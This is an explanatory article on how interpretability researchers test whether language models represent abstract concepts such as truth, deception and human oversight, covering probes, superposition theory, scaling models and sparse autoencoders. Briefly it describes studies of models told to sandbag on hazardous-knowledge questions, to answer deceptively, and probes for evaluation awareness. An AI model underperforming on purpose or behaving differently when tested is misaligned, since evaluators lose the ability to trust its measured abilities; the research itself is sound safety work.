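# Whether Abstract Concepts Such as Deception, Power and Oversight Appear Only in Larger Language Models

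## What it means for a model to represent a concept

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one piece at a time. Its designers do not write concepts into it, but researchers who inspect the numbers inside such models find patterns that correspond to particular ideas, such as the tense of a verb, the language of a passage or the truth of a simple statement. It is less clear whether patterns for more abstract ideas, including deception, power, the model itself and human oversight of AI, exist in models of every size or only in larger ones.

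Whether smaller models represent these concepts affects how much warning people would get of a dangerous goal. A goal about gaining power or escaping oversight seems to need some internal representation of power or oversight. If only highly capable models have those representations, weaker models cannot have the goals either, so developers who find nothing wrong when they test a weaker model learn little about its successors.

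How far that reasoning goes depends on what "having a representation" means, and researchers use the phrase for several different findings.

### Activations and directions

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so the list for "bank" can reflect "river" earlier in the sentence. A feed-forward network then processes the list at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that the list after a layer equals the list after the previous layer plus whatever the two parts have added. An activation is the list at one layer for one token. Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, has 32 layers, and each activation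 has 4,096 numbers.

The parameters are the numbers that determine what each layer computes, and the developer sets them in two stages. During pretraining, the developer adjusts them so that the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. During post-training, the developer adjusts them further, using example conversations and feedback, to turn the text predictor into an assistant.

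An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed list of 4,096 numbers. The dot product w · h measures how far an activation h extends along a direction w, and is calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding the products. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models represent concepts as directions, so w · h measures how strongly a concept is present. Researchers call a direction that responds to one recognisable property of the input a feature. They look for directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. This happens partly because models seem to store more features than they have dimensions.

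The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that every concept has a direction, is false because some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is only that some concepts have directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) object in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that nobody could refute the weak version, since a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the "some". They propose that any claim should name the model, layer, concept and dataset, and state whether it concerns how a model forms a representation or how it uses one. This is sensible for claims about model size too, since "Models above ten billion parameters represent deception" cannot be tested without these details.

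### Building and scoring a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to tell whether a concept is present. The simplest kind uses a difference of means. The researcher collects sentences with the concept and sentences without it, records one activation for each, averages the two groups separately and subtracts:

w = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

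The score of a new sentence is then w · h. Suppose, with invented numbers, that activations have only two entries and the concept is truth.

| Statement | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| True 1 | (4, 2) | 10 |
| True 2 | (3, 3) | 9 |
| True 3 | (2, 1) | 5 |
| False 1 | (3, 2) | 8 |
| False 2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| False 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The true statements average (3, 2) and the false ones (1, 1), so the direction, their difference, is (2, 1). The first true statement scores 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 10, and the others are scored the same way. The usual summary of such scores is the AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine true-false pairs, all except True 3 against False 1, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The accuracy is only 4/6, or about 0.67, with a cut-off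 of 5.5, halfway between the two groups' average scores. In real work the researcher would also score new statements, because these six helped to set the direction.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built a probe of this kind in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to distinguish testing from real use. One of their contrasting pairs consists of a question about whether the model is aware of being evaluated, answered yes in one version and no in the other. The best resulting direction, at layer 23 of 80, reached an AUROC of 0.816 on a benchmark of test and deployment prompts. A random direction at the same layer reached 0.517, and a classifier using only prompt length reached 0.584. The comparison with prompt length matters more than the one with chance, because test questions tend to look different from ordinary requests. The 0.816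 is also slightly inflated, since the team chose the layer by its score on the same benchmark.

### Four senses of "represented"

In the weakest sense, a model represents a concept if the concept is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it from the model's activations. This is often easy to achieve. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ambition, envy, democracy and investigation in seven models with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters. For ambition in Llama-3-8B, they reached 87% accuracy by averaging the lists of numbers for the words of a passage before the first layer had processed them. At that stage the lists depend only on which words occur, so most of the success on short passages does not depend on how the words fit together. In longer stories, the averages no longer tracked ambition, but the score of a probe on the latest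 token at layer 13 rose and fell as ambitious sentences came and went.

A concept is distinct when it has its own direction, separate from those of things that usually accompany it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a probe for politicians. A probe trained to distinguish politicians' names from other people's names may instead find a feature for politics in general, while one trained to distinguish them from random words may find a feature for people. The choice of negative examples therefore determines which alternative explanations researchers can rule out.

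A concept is abstract when a single direction represents it across contexts, including different topics, sentence forms and ways of showing the same thing. Barez and colleagues include this generality in their definition of a concept as a reusable unit of information that one can identify across different instances.

Finally, a concept is used when the model's behaviour depends on it. A probe cannot show this, however accurate it is, because later layers may not use the information it detects. The four senses require progressively more evidence, but meeting a later one does not guarantee meeting the earlier ones. For example, a direction can affect behaviour and still represent something other than the concept it is labelled with.

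### A hard case

Suppose a team finds a direction in a model's activations that separates true from false sentences almost perfectly when the sentences have the form "The city of Lima is in Peru". The direction fails on a second dataset, where the sentences contain "not". When the team removes the direction while the model is running, the model's answers do not change. These results leave open whether the model represents truth.

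Truth looks decodable on the first dataset, provided that the probe did not learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to name the part of speech of each word, and a probe with a hidden layer was right 97.3% of the time. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe to predict those tags. It still reached 92.8%, which it could only do by memorising each word's tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, so its accuracy on the real task is much stronger evidence about what the model represents.

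The check is hard to use for comparing models of different sizes, because the control score depends on the model as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random tags fell substantially when the probes read a model with random weights. Some checks with a similar name are much weaker. Abdelwahab and colleagues shuffled the labels during training, tested on the correct labels and saw accuracy drop to about 50%. A probe that memorised everything would show the same drop, because shuffled labels teach it nothing about the correct ones. Their other check is more informative. They restricted a probe to 80 numbers per activation, and it kept most of its accuracy.

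The second dataset can show that the direction is not distinct. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied this kind of failure in the LLaMA-2 models. In plain sentences about cities, truth goes together with close association. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, and the sentence that joins them is true. Inserting "not" makes the sentence false, but the words are still associated. Similarly, the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model gives a sentence correlates with its truth at 0.85 for plain city sentences and at −0.63 for negated ones. An AUROC near 0.5 on the negated sentences would mean that the direction does not separate true from false there, while one near zero would mean that it consistently ranks false sentences above true ones, as a direction for association should.

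Marks and Tegmark tested the likelihood explanation by training probes on nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. Those probes did worse than chance at identifying truth on some datasets where truth and likelihood diverge. The models therefore had truth-related information beyond plausibility, but the direction in the hard case has not passed such a test.

That direction is also not abstract, though the model may have another one that is. When Marks and Tegmark trained probes on city sentences together with their negations, so that association alone no longer predicted the answer, the probes generalised better to other negated sentences. The first probe had failed because it lacked suitable training data. Lee and colleagues describe a starker example, from a small model that had learned the board game Othello from records of play. Linear probes for whether a square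 held a black or a white stone were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The model had encoded the stones by player rather than by colour, which was what the researchers first tested. A failed probe may also mean that the concept is not represented linearly, or that the researcher looked at the wrong layer.

That leaves the result of the removal. To remove a direction, one subtracts from each activation its component along w:

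h′ = h − (h · w / w · w) w

In the two-number example, this turns (4, 2) into (0, 0) and (3, 3) into (−0.6, 1.2), so both now score zero. The original probe no longer distinguishes them, but the information may survive elsewhere. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a simple example in which a model writes the same answer twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first entry. Deleting that entry leaves (0, y). A new probe can recover y exactly from the second entry, and so can the rest of the model.

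Jiang found this in small sequence models that track things such as the depth of nested brackets. After Jiang removed one direction, refitted probes recovered their original accuracy in every case. Jiang then kept removing directions until no linear probe could beat chance. In two small pretrained models, this eliminated 71% and 89% of task accuracy, while removing random sets of directions of the same size eliminated less than 3%. Most of the models' accuracy therefore depended on representations that had looked irrelevant. The tasks were narrow, and the figures may not carry over to a concept like truth in a large assistant, but checking with refitted probes takes almost no extra work and can be done on any model.

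Thoroughly removing information from a model can still leave its behaviour unchanged. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) describes an experiment on a model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Information about how key words were related was erased until probes could do no better than guess, but the expected drop in the model's performance did not occur. Barez and colleagues caution that even this does not prove the information is unused, since a model may reach the same answer another way. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out a fuller protocol, which tests whether the information is present, whether performance drops without it, whether the drop is larger than when an equal amount of random information is removed, and whether putting the information back restores performance.

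In the hard case, then, the team can decode truth from the model on one kind of sentence. This evidence does not show either that the direction represents truth or that the model lacks a representation of truth. The team cannot tell whether the model uses the direction until they refit the probe.

### Testing use directly

A concept that passes the decoding tests may still have little effect on what the model does. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a nine-billion-parameter model from Google, while instructing the model to answer deceptively when judging whether statements were true. They split its activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. They then ranked the features by how closely each lined up with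 the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features. The probe's direction as a whole did influence the answers, so the model was using the concept of truth here, but much of what made the probe accurate did not drive the output.

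The gap between what probes can decode and what a model uses can be wider. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that probes could decode many task variables from a non-language model that solves Sudoku and mazes, yet removing the decoded directions had little more effect than removing random ones. Given Jiang's result, this mainly shows that those particular directions were not special.

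Steering tests whether a model uses a direction by adding a multiple of it, h + αw, rather than removing it, and checking whether the output changes. Marks and Tegmark did this with statements about the meanings of Spanish words, using directions learned from other datasets. They scored the effect so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels false statements as true as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference-of-means direction from city sentences and their negations scored 0.85. A direction from logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a linear classifier, scored 0.33 on the same training data, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Logistic regression finds the best boundary between two groups, and its direction will tilt away from the concept if that avoids interference from another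 feature. Two directions can therefore classify a concept equally well but differ greatly in how much they change the model's behaviour.

In the same experiment, their difference-of-means direction from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70, even though it is generally a poor guide to truth, possibly because truth and likelihood happen to go together in the Spanish sentences. Successful steering shows that behaviour depends on something along the direction, but identifying which concept the direction represents requires separate evidence. Steering can also disturb several features at once, as Barez and colleagues warn, or work on one dataset and fail on the next.

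Failed steering is no easier to interpret than successful steering. Nguyen and colleagues told their model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding or subtracting their test-versus-deployment direction recovered less than 5% of the loss, while adding a sentence to the prompt recovered 83%. The model may have been following the instruction to underperform without using any representation of being tested. The steering may equally have been too weak, since the team tried only two strengths for adding the direction and two for subtracting it.

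### Four things called "scale"

A claim that a concept "appears with scale" can refer to any of four quantities that often rise together. Here, model scale means only the number of parameters. The cleanest way to study its effect is to vary that number while holding the training text fixed. Gurnee and colleagues could do this with Pythia, a family of open models trained on one public corpus. Across seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they found that some features gained dedicated neurons as size grew, others split into finer ones, and many hardly changed.

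Model size affects the measurement because larger models usually have longer activations, which give a probe more numbers to work with. In the ambition experiment, probes at layer 15 reached 91% in Llama-3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, and 89% in Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose activations have 896. When Abdelwahab and colleagues reduced both to 80 numbers, the larger model scored 80% and the smaller one 82%. The two models also come from different developers and learned from different data, so neither comparison isolates the effect of size.

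The amount and kind of training data matter separately from model size. Barez and colleagues describe three models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, whose data were filtered differently; filtering could remove knowledge related to biological hazards. Frequency in the data may also affect the form a representation takes. Lee and colleagues report that researchers found linear representations in two language models for relations whose members often occur together in the training text, such as a country and its capital, but not for rarer pairings, such as a company and its chief executive. Representations can also change during training while model size stays fixed. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, cites work on copies of a model saved during training, in which concepts related to trustworthiness became linearly separable early in pretraining.

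General capability is what a model can do across tasks. It tends to grow with parameters and data, but post-training can change it without changing the number of parameters. A difference in capability can be mistaken for a difference in concepts. For example, a model that does not know where Lima is will show no difference between true and false sentences about the city's location, even if it has a representation of truth. Marks and Tegmark therefore limited their main datasets to statements that their models were very likely to understand.

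Unlike the other factors, dictionary size is a property of the measuring tool. It is the number of features a sparse autoencoder can use, and the researcher chooses it. The autoencoder in the Gemma experiment had 16,384 features for a single layer. A concept missing from a dictionary of that size may appear in a larger one trained on the same layer, even though the model is unchanged.

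## Why a larger model can hold more concepts

A model with more parameters can usually store more features and recognise more things in text. Theories of neural network learning predict which concepts get that extra capacity, and whether a concept appears suddenly or gradually as models grow. Researchers developed most of these theories using very small networks and artificial data, so that they would know exactly which features exist.

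### Room for features

An activation of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. A model can store more features than that by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Overlapping features interfere with one another, so when one is present, the readings for the others change too. This does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

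Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in a toy model that later theorists have built on. Its input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

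The matrix W holds one direction Wᵢ for each feature, Wᵀh takes the dot product of h with each direction, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the loss, a measure of error:

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², averaged over inputs

The importance Iᵢ stands for how much a feature would help a real model's predictions. Without the ReLU, the loss reduces to a simpler form:

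L ≈ Σ Iᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)², with the second sum over pairs of different features

The first sum shrinks when a feature gets a direction of length 1, and the second grows when directions overlap. In this linear version, storing more than m features never lowers the total. The ReLU changes this because it removes negative interference. If two features point in opposite directions along one axis and only one is present, the other's reading is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero. Errors occur only when both features are present and cancel out.

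In this invented example, five features have importances 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and h has two dimensions. For simplicity, each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, and always has value 1 when present. The table gives the average loss for three arrangements.

| p | Two features at right angles, three dropped | Four features in opposite pairs, one dropped | Five features in a pentagon |
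|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **0.60** | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | **0.15** | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0023 | **0.0008** |

For example, at p = 0.2 both members of an opposite pair are present 4% of the time, and the network then misses both, which adds 0.04 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4) = 0.112 to the error. The dropped feature is present 20% of the time and adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, for a total of about 0.15. In the pentagon, the directions have length 1.2 and b is −0.45, which exactly cancels the interference when only one feature is present. Elhage and colleagues found the same sequence in trained networks. When features were always present, the networks kept only the two most important. They stored four in opposite pairs at 80% sparsity and all five in a pentagon at 90%.

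The same arithmetic shows why a feature below some importance gets no direction. Let feature A already have an axis. Adding B in the opposite direction costs p²(I_A + I_B), and leaving B out costs pI_B. Adding B therefore pays only if

I_B / I_A > p / (1 − p)

At p = 0.1, the better of the two arrangements leaves B out altogether unless B is at least one-ninth as important as A. Elhage and colleagues saw this kind of abrupt boundary when they trained networks with two features and one dimension, but they were unsure how much would carry over to real models.

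The switch is abrupt for a single feature, but the total number stored can rise smoothly. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, enlarged the toy model to 10,000 equally important features, with about 50 present in each input. In narrow networks, some features had directions and the rest had almost none. The first group grew steadily with the width m until it included every feature. The width required for this is roughly proportional to E log(n/E), where E is the average number of features present. When some features were more common than others, networks tended to represent the common ones first and needed more width to represent every feature. A direction picks up interference whenever other features are present but is useful only when its own feature is present, so rare features are the last ones worth storing.

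Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how wide an activation has to be in principle. Suppose that at most k of m possible features are present at once, and that a dot product must recover each one to within a fixed error ε. They proved that, up to constant factors, a width of k² log m is enough and a width of (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary. The first half has a short proof:

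1. Choose m directions of length 1 at random. With a width of 4 ln(m)/μ², some choice keeps every overlap below μ.
2. Set μ = ε/k. The k features present then disturb any reading by less than k × ε/k = ε.
3. Substituting μ gives a sufficient width of 4k² ln(m)/ε².

With k = 4 and ε = 0.5, a width of 4,096 can hold almost nine million features. Doubling the width would square that number, but doubling k would require four times the width to hold the same number of features. The width Guo and colleagues found grows more slowly with the number of features present, because training minimises average error, whereas the bound requires every possible combination of features to be readable.

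If few features are present at once, limited storage is probably not the only reason a small model lacks a particular concept. The model also needs parameters that recognise the concept in text, and it has to learn them during training. Extra width may not all go to new concepts. In the small networks of *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), rarer tasks needed greater width. But when a few tasks dominated the data, the networks used part of any extra width to represent those tasks in additional directions.

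### Common skills before rare ones

Toy models of superposition start with a list of features and ask which ones fit. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, instead tried to explain an observation about real models: average loss falls smoothly as models grow, while particular abilities sometimes appear abruptly. They assumed that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they called quanta, and that a model either has a given one or does not. Models learn them in order of usefulness. The chance that a random piece of text calls for the kth skill follows a power law:

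p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

If every missing skill adds the same amount of error to the text that needs it, a model with the first n skills has an excess loss proportional to the sum of p_k over all k > n. That sum is approximately proportional to n^−α, so the loss falls smoothly as n grows. If each skill also takes up the same number of parameters, loss falls as the same power of model size.

Suppose that α = 1, so p_k = 0.608/k², and that each skill needs 1,000 parameters. A model's error is 1 on text that requires a skill it lacks and 0 on all other text.

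| Parameters | Skills learned | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.058 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.030 |
| 40,000 | 40 | 0.015 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.006 |

Each doubling of model size roughly halves the error. The 100th skill matters for only 0.006% of text. When a model learns it, the error on that text drops from 1 to 0 at once, but the average error falls by only about 1%, which is too little to notice.

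Data can be the limit instead. If a model needs 100 examples of a skill to learn it, then 100,000 training examples are enough for only 24 skills, however many parameters the model has. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combines the two limits in one formula, where the number of skills a model learns depends on its size and the amount of distinct data.

Michaud and colleagues tested their account on 500 artificial tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each task, the network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones included an odd number of ones. Networks learned each task abruptly, roughly from the most common to the rarest, while the average loss fell smoothly. The results for language models were less clear. In the Pythia family, loss fell as a power law with an exponent α of about 0.083 across the six smaller models.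 Loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. This fits the quantization model if most tokens depend on several skills, but Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that it also fits a theory in which learning is gradual throughout.

They also grouped 10,000 tokens by the parameters involved in predicting them, to estimate how often a small Pythia model used each skill. When the groups were ranked by size, their sizes fell as a power law with an exponent of −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08. The uncertainty was at least 0.2, so this result only weakly supports the prediction.

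Later work has relaxed two of the original assumptions. Michaud and colleagues treated skills as independent, whereas *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) orders them by dependency, with later skills being more numerous and each typically needed less often. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) separates how rare a feature is from how much it matters for prediction. Rarity determines how much training data a model must process before the feature appears, while importance for prediction determines how much loss the model incurs until then.

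### Strong distinctions before weak ones

In the quantization model, a concept is either present or absent. An older theory describes concepts that split off from broader ones. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) studies networks that learn which properties belong to which items. These networks have two layers of weights and no ReLU, so the course of learning can be solved exactly.

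Suppose a table lists the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. One property belongs to all four, one to both animals, one to both plants, and each item has one of its own. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, breaks this table into independent patterns. Each pattern pairs a contrast between items with the properties that vary along with it, and its singular value s measures its strength. The value of s is √3, or about 1.73, for animals against plants, and 1 for both canary against salmon and oak against rose.

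To find how fast the network learns a pattern of strength s, let u and v be the weights that carry the pattern through the first and second layers. The network currently reproduces the pattern with strength a = uv.

1. Training changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error multiplied by the other weight. With τ setting the time scale, τ du/dt = v(s − uv) and τ dv/dt = u(s − uv).
2. By the product rule, τ da/dt = (u² + v²)(s − a).
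3. If both weights start small and equal, u² = v² = a, so τ da/dt = 2a(s − a). Learning is slow while a is near zero, speeds up as a grows, and slows again as a approaches s.
4. Rearranging gives dt = (τ/2) da / [a(s − a)], and the fraction 1/[a(s − a)] equals (1/s)[1/a + 1/(s − a)].
5. Integrating from the starting strength a₀ gives t = (τ/2s) ln[a(s − a₀) / (a₀(s − a))].
6. At the halfway point a = s/2, so t = (τ/2s) ln[(s − a₀)/a₀].

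Learning time is therefore roughly proportional to 1/s. With a₀ = 0.001, the network has half learned the difference between animals and plants at 2.2τ, and the difference between canary and salmon at 3.5τ. At 2.2τ, the difference between canary and salmon has reached only 7% of its final strength. Smaller starting weights lengthen the delay before each difference is learned and make the rise sharper relative to that delay. A network with a single layer of weights learns all the patterns at about the same time.

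A network with N hidden units can hold at most N patterns, so its size limits how many it can learn. The training data also matters, because s is an average over the training examples and is therefore lower for distinctions that rarely appear. Some patterns are too weak for the network to learn at all. Saxe and colleagues considered a category hidden among 1,000 items and 1,600 properties. At one level of background noise, the network could learn a category of 40 items sharing 40 properties, but by their formula, a category of 30 items sharing 30 properties would be too weak to learn.

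Broad distinctions come first in this theory only because they usually explain more of the data. A concept can apply widely and still have a small s if its instances share few properties. Two papers from 2026 support the link between strength and learning order in other simplified networks. In *Neural Quadratic Forms*, the time a feature takes to appear is again inversely proportional to its strength. In *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery*, the number of examples needed to detect a feature is inversely proportional to the square of its strength, so a feature a tenth as strong needs a hundred times as many.

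### When a direction becomes abstract

None of this guarantees that a model uses one direction for a concept across contexts. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) derives exact solutions for how a model learns to do so. In its main example, objects are square or round and red or blue. The difference between the mean representations of red squares and red circles gives a direction for shape among red objects, and the same calculation for blue objects gives another. The paper's measure of abstraction, α (unrelated to the exponent above), is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles.

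The value of α affects how well a probe trained in one context works in another. In their approximation, if a probe trained on red objects would misclassify 2% of blue objects at α = 1, it would misclassify 16% at α = 0.5 and do no better than guessing at α = 0.

Abstraction falls when a model's activations also depend on particular combinations of shape and colour. Let ν be the strength of that dependence divided by the strength of shape itself, with νx for the inputs and νy for the outputs that the network learns to produce. In a linear network with one hidden layer, training ends at

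α = (1 − √(νx νy)) / (1 + √(νx νy))

For example, νx = 0.5 and νy = 0.08 give α = 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. With nine hidden layers instead of one, their formula gives 0.82. Depth helps if and only if the outputs are more abstract than the inputs.

Abstraction can also peak and then decline. If the starting weights are small, the two directions may stay almost parallel for a long time before their alignment settles at a lower level, so a checkpoint from the middle of training could have a more abstract concept than the finished model. With a ReLU, abstraction depends more on the inputs and less on the outputs. Small image networks followed the main predictions about depth and starting weights. The evidence from language models concerns a side result, that functions like the ReLU weaken abstraction. Bypassing one such function in Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, brought the directions for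 18 bilingual concepts closer to parallel and improved probe accuracy by about one percentage point on average. This experiment did not test whether larger language models form more abstract concepts.

### What the theories predict for oversight of AI

Human oversight of AI is a rare topic in text, and the concept covers situations that are described in very different words, such as an engineer reading a log, a regulator requesting documents and a user pressing a stop button. All the theories suggest that a model would acquire the concept late, but they differ on what a smaller model would have instead.

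In the toy models of superposition, a small network would have no direction for oversight, because the concept would seldom help its predictions. The room oversight needs would also depend on which features its direction overlaps with. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, show that the interference between two features depends on how much their directions overlap and on how often and how strongly they are present together. Oversight could overlap with a feature for medieval farming with little interference, but it would interfere more often with a feature for computer security, because the two would appear together more often.

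If understanding oversight is a single skill, the quantization model also predicts that the concept is missing below some model size and then appears all at once. If it combines several skills, such as recognising AI systems, tracking who has authority and noticing monitoring, the ability to handle text about oversight would improve in several steps. If skills depend on one another, a model might not learn the concept until it has learned other skills, even when examples of oversight are plentiful.

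Under Saxe and colleagues' account, a smaller model would have a broader concept, perhaps one of supervision that does not distinguish an AI system from an employee. A probe for AI oversight could score well on such a model by detecting supervision in general, so researchers could decode AI oversight from models too small to represent it as a separate concept. Yang and colleagues' theory allows for another intermediate state, in which a model has one direction for oversight in stories and a different one for oversight in technical documents. A probe trained on the stories would then do badly on the documents, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model lacked the concept.

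The theories also differ on the extent to which more data can make up for a smaller model. In the quantization model, adding text about oversight moves the concept up the list and so lowers the model size needed to learn it. With the exponent that fits Pythia, ten times as much such text would lower the required size about eightfold. In the theory of Yang and colleagues, which assumes that every combination of concept and context is equally common, more examples of the same kind would speed up learning but not change the final level of abstraction. Raising that level would take data in which oversight affects the text in the same way across contexts, or sometimes a deeper network.

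## How the number of features found depends on the autoencoder's size

To test these predictions on a real model, researchers need a list of its features. A probe can only test for a concept that someone has already chosen, but a sparse autoencoder produces a long list of features from unlabelled text, and researchers work out afterwards what each one responds to. The contents of the list depend partly on the dictionary size.

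### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two layers. Researchers train it on activations that they record at one layer while a finished language model processes a large body of text. For an activation h, there are three steps:

1. The encoder gives every feature in the dictionary a value, fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ). The weights eᵢ determine what the feature responds to, and the constant bᵢ sets a threshold. Most values come out as zero.
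2. The decoder multiplies each value by that feature's direction dᵢ and adds up the results. This gives a reconstruction, ĥ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ, where c is a fixed list of constants.
3. Training adjusts the weights, directions and constants to minimise a loss, averaged over the recorded activations: L = |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|

The first term of the loss measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. The second penalizes the total activity of the features, which encourages the autoencoder to use only a few of them at a time. Each feature's value is multiplied by |dᵢ|, the length of its direction, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking every value and lengthening every direction to match. The researcher chooses λ to set the balance between the two terms.

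Suppose, with invented numbers, that the colour blue adds (4, 0) to a model's activations and a square shape adds (0, 3). Text about a blue square then produces the activation (4, 3). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) for blue and (0, 1) for square can rebuild it exactly, using the values 4 and 3. The error is zero, and with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × (4 + 3) = 0.7.

In this example, the dictionary entries match the model's features. Nobody knows the true features of a real model, and most criticisms of autoencoders concern how well the entries match them.

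### Three dictionaries for one model

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and each autoencoder accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many features in the larger autoencoders were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

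All three autoencoders read the same layer of the same model, so any difference between their dictionaries comes from the autoencoders. The smallest dictionary had a feature for San Francisco, which was replaced by two more specific features in the middle dictionary and eleven in the largest, a pattern called feature splitting. Other features in the larger dictionaries had no counterpart in the smallest. For example, both larger dictionaries had a group of features about earthquakes, but none of the nearest features in the smallest dictionary seemed related to earthquakes.

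Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary. To test for a feature, they gave the model a prompt that named the concept, took the five most active features on the last token, and had Claude describe what each one responded to. A person then judged whether any description was specific to that concept. A concept can fail this test and still be represented by a combination of features. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City.

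The team thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. Finding them all with the same methods would take much more computation than training the model did.

### How common a concept has to be

Whether a concept had its own feature depended mainly on how often the concept appeared in text. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In all three dictionaries, a concept was more likely than not to have its own feature once its frequency passed a threshold slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of live features in that dictionary.

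| Features in dictionary | Dead | Live | Frequency at which a concept probably has its own feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million | about once in 1 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | about once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | about once in 12 million tokens |

A simple argument explains most of this rule. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give the first three steps:

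1. Suppose that concept k is present in a fraction p_k of activations. Whenever it is present, the loss is 1 if the concept has no feature and λ if it has one.
2. Adding a feature for concept k therefore lowers the average loss by p_k(1 − λ).
3. With N features, the autoencoder achieves the lowest loss by assigning them to the N most common concepts.
4. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the kth most common item has a frequency of c/k for some constant c. If concepts do too, the rarest concept with its own feature has a frequency of c/N.

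The measured thresholds imply that c is slightly below 1. The argument closely resembles the quantization model of how language models learn skills, but it applies to the autoencoder used to find the features.

For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens (p = 10⁻⁹) to have its own feature, the dictionary needs about 1/p, or one billion, live features. That is 85 times as many live features as the largest dictionary had. If 65% of the features were dead, as in that dictionary, the new one would need nearly three billion in total. Training would also take more text. If a concept has to appear 100 times for an autoencoder to learn it, this concept requires 100 billion tokens, compared with about 100 million for a concept just common enough to have a feature in the smallest dictionary.

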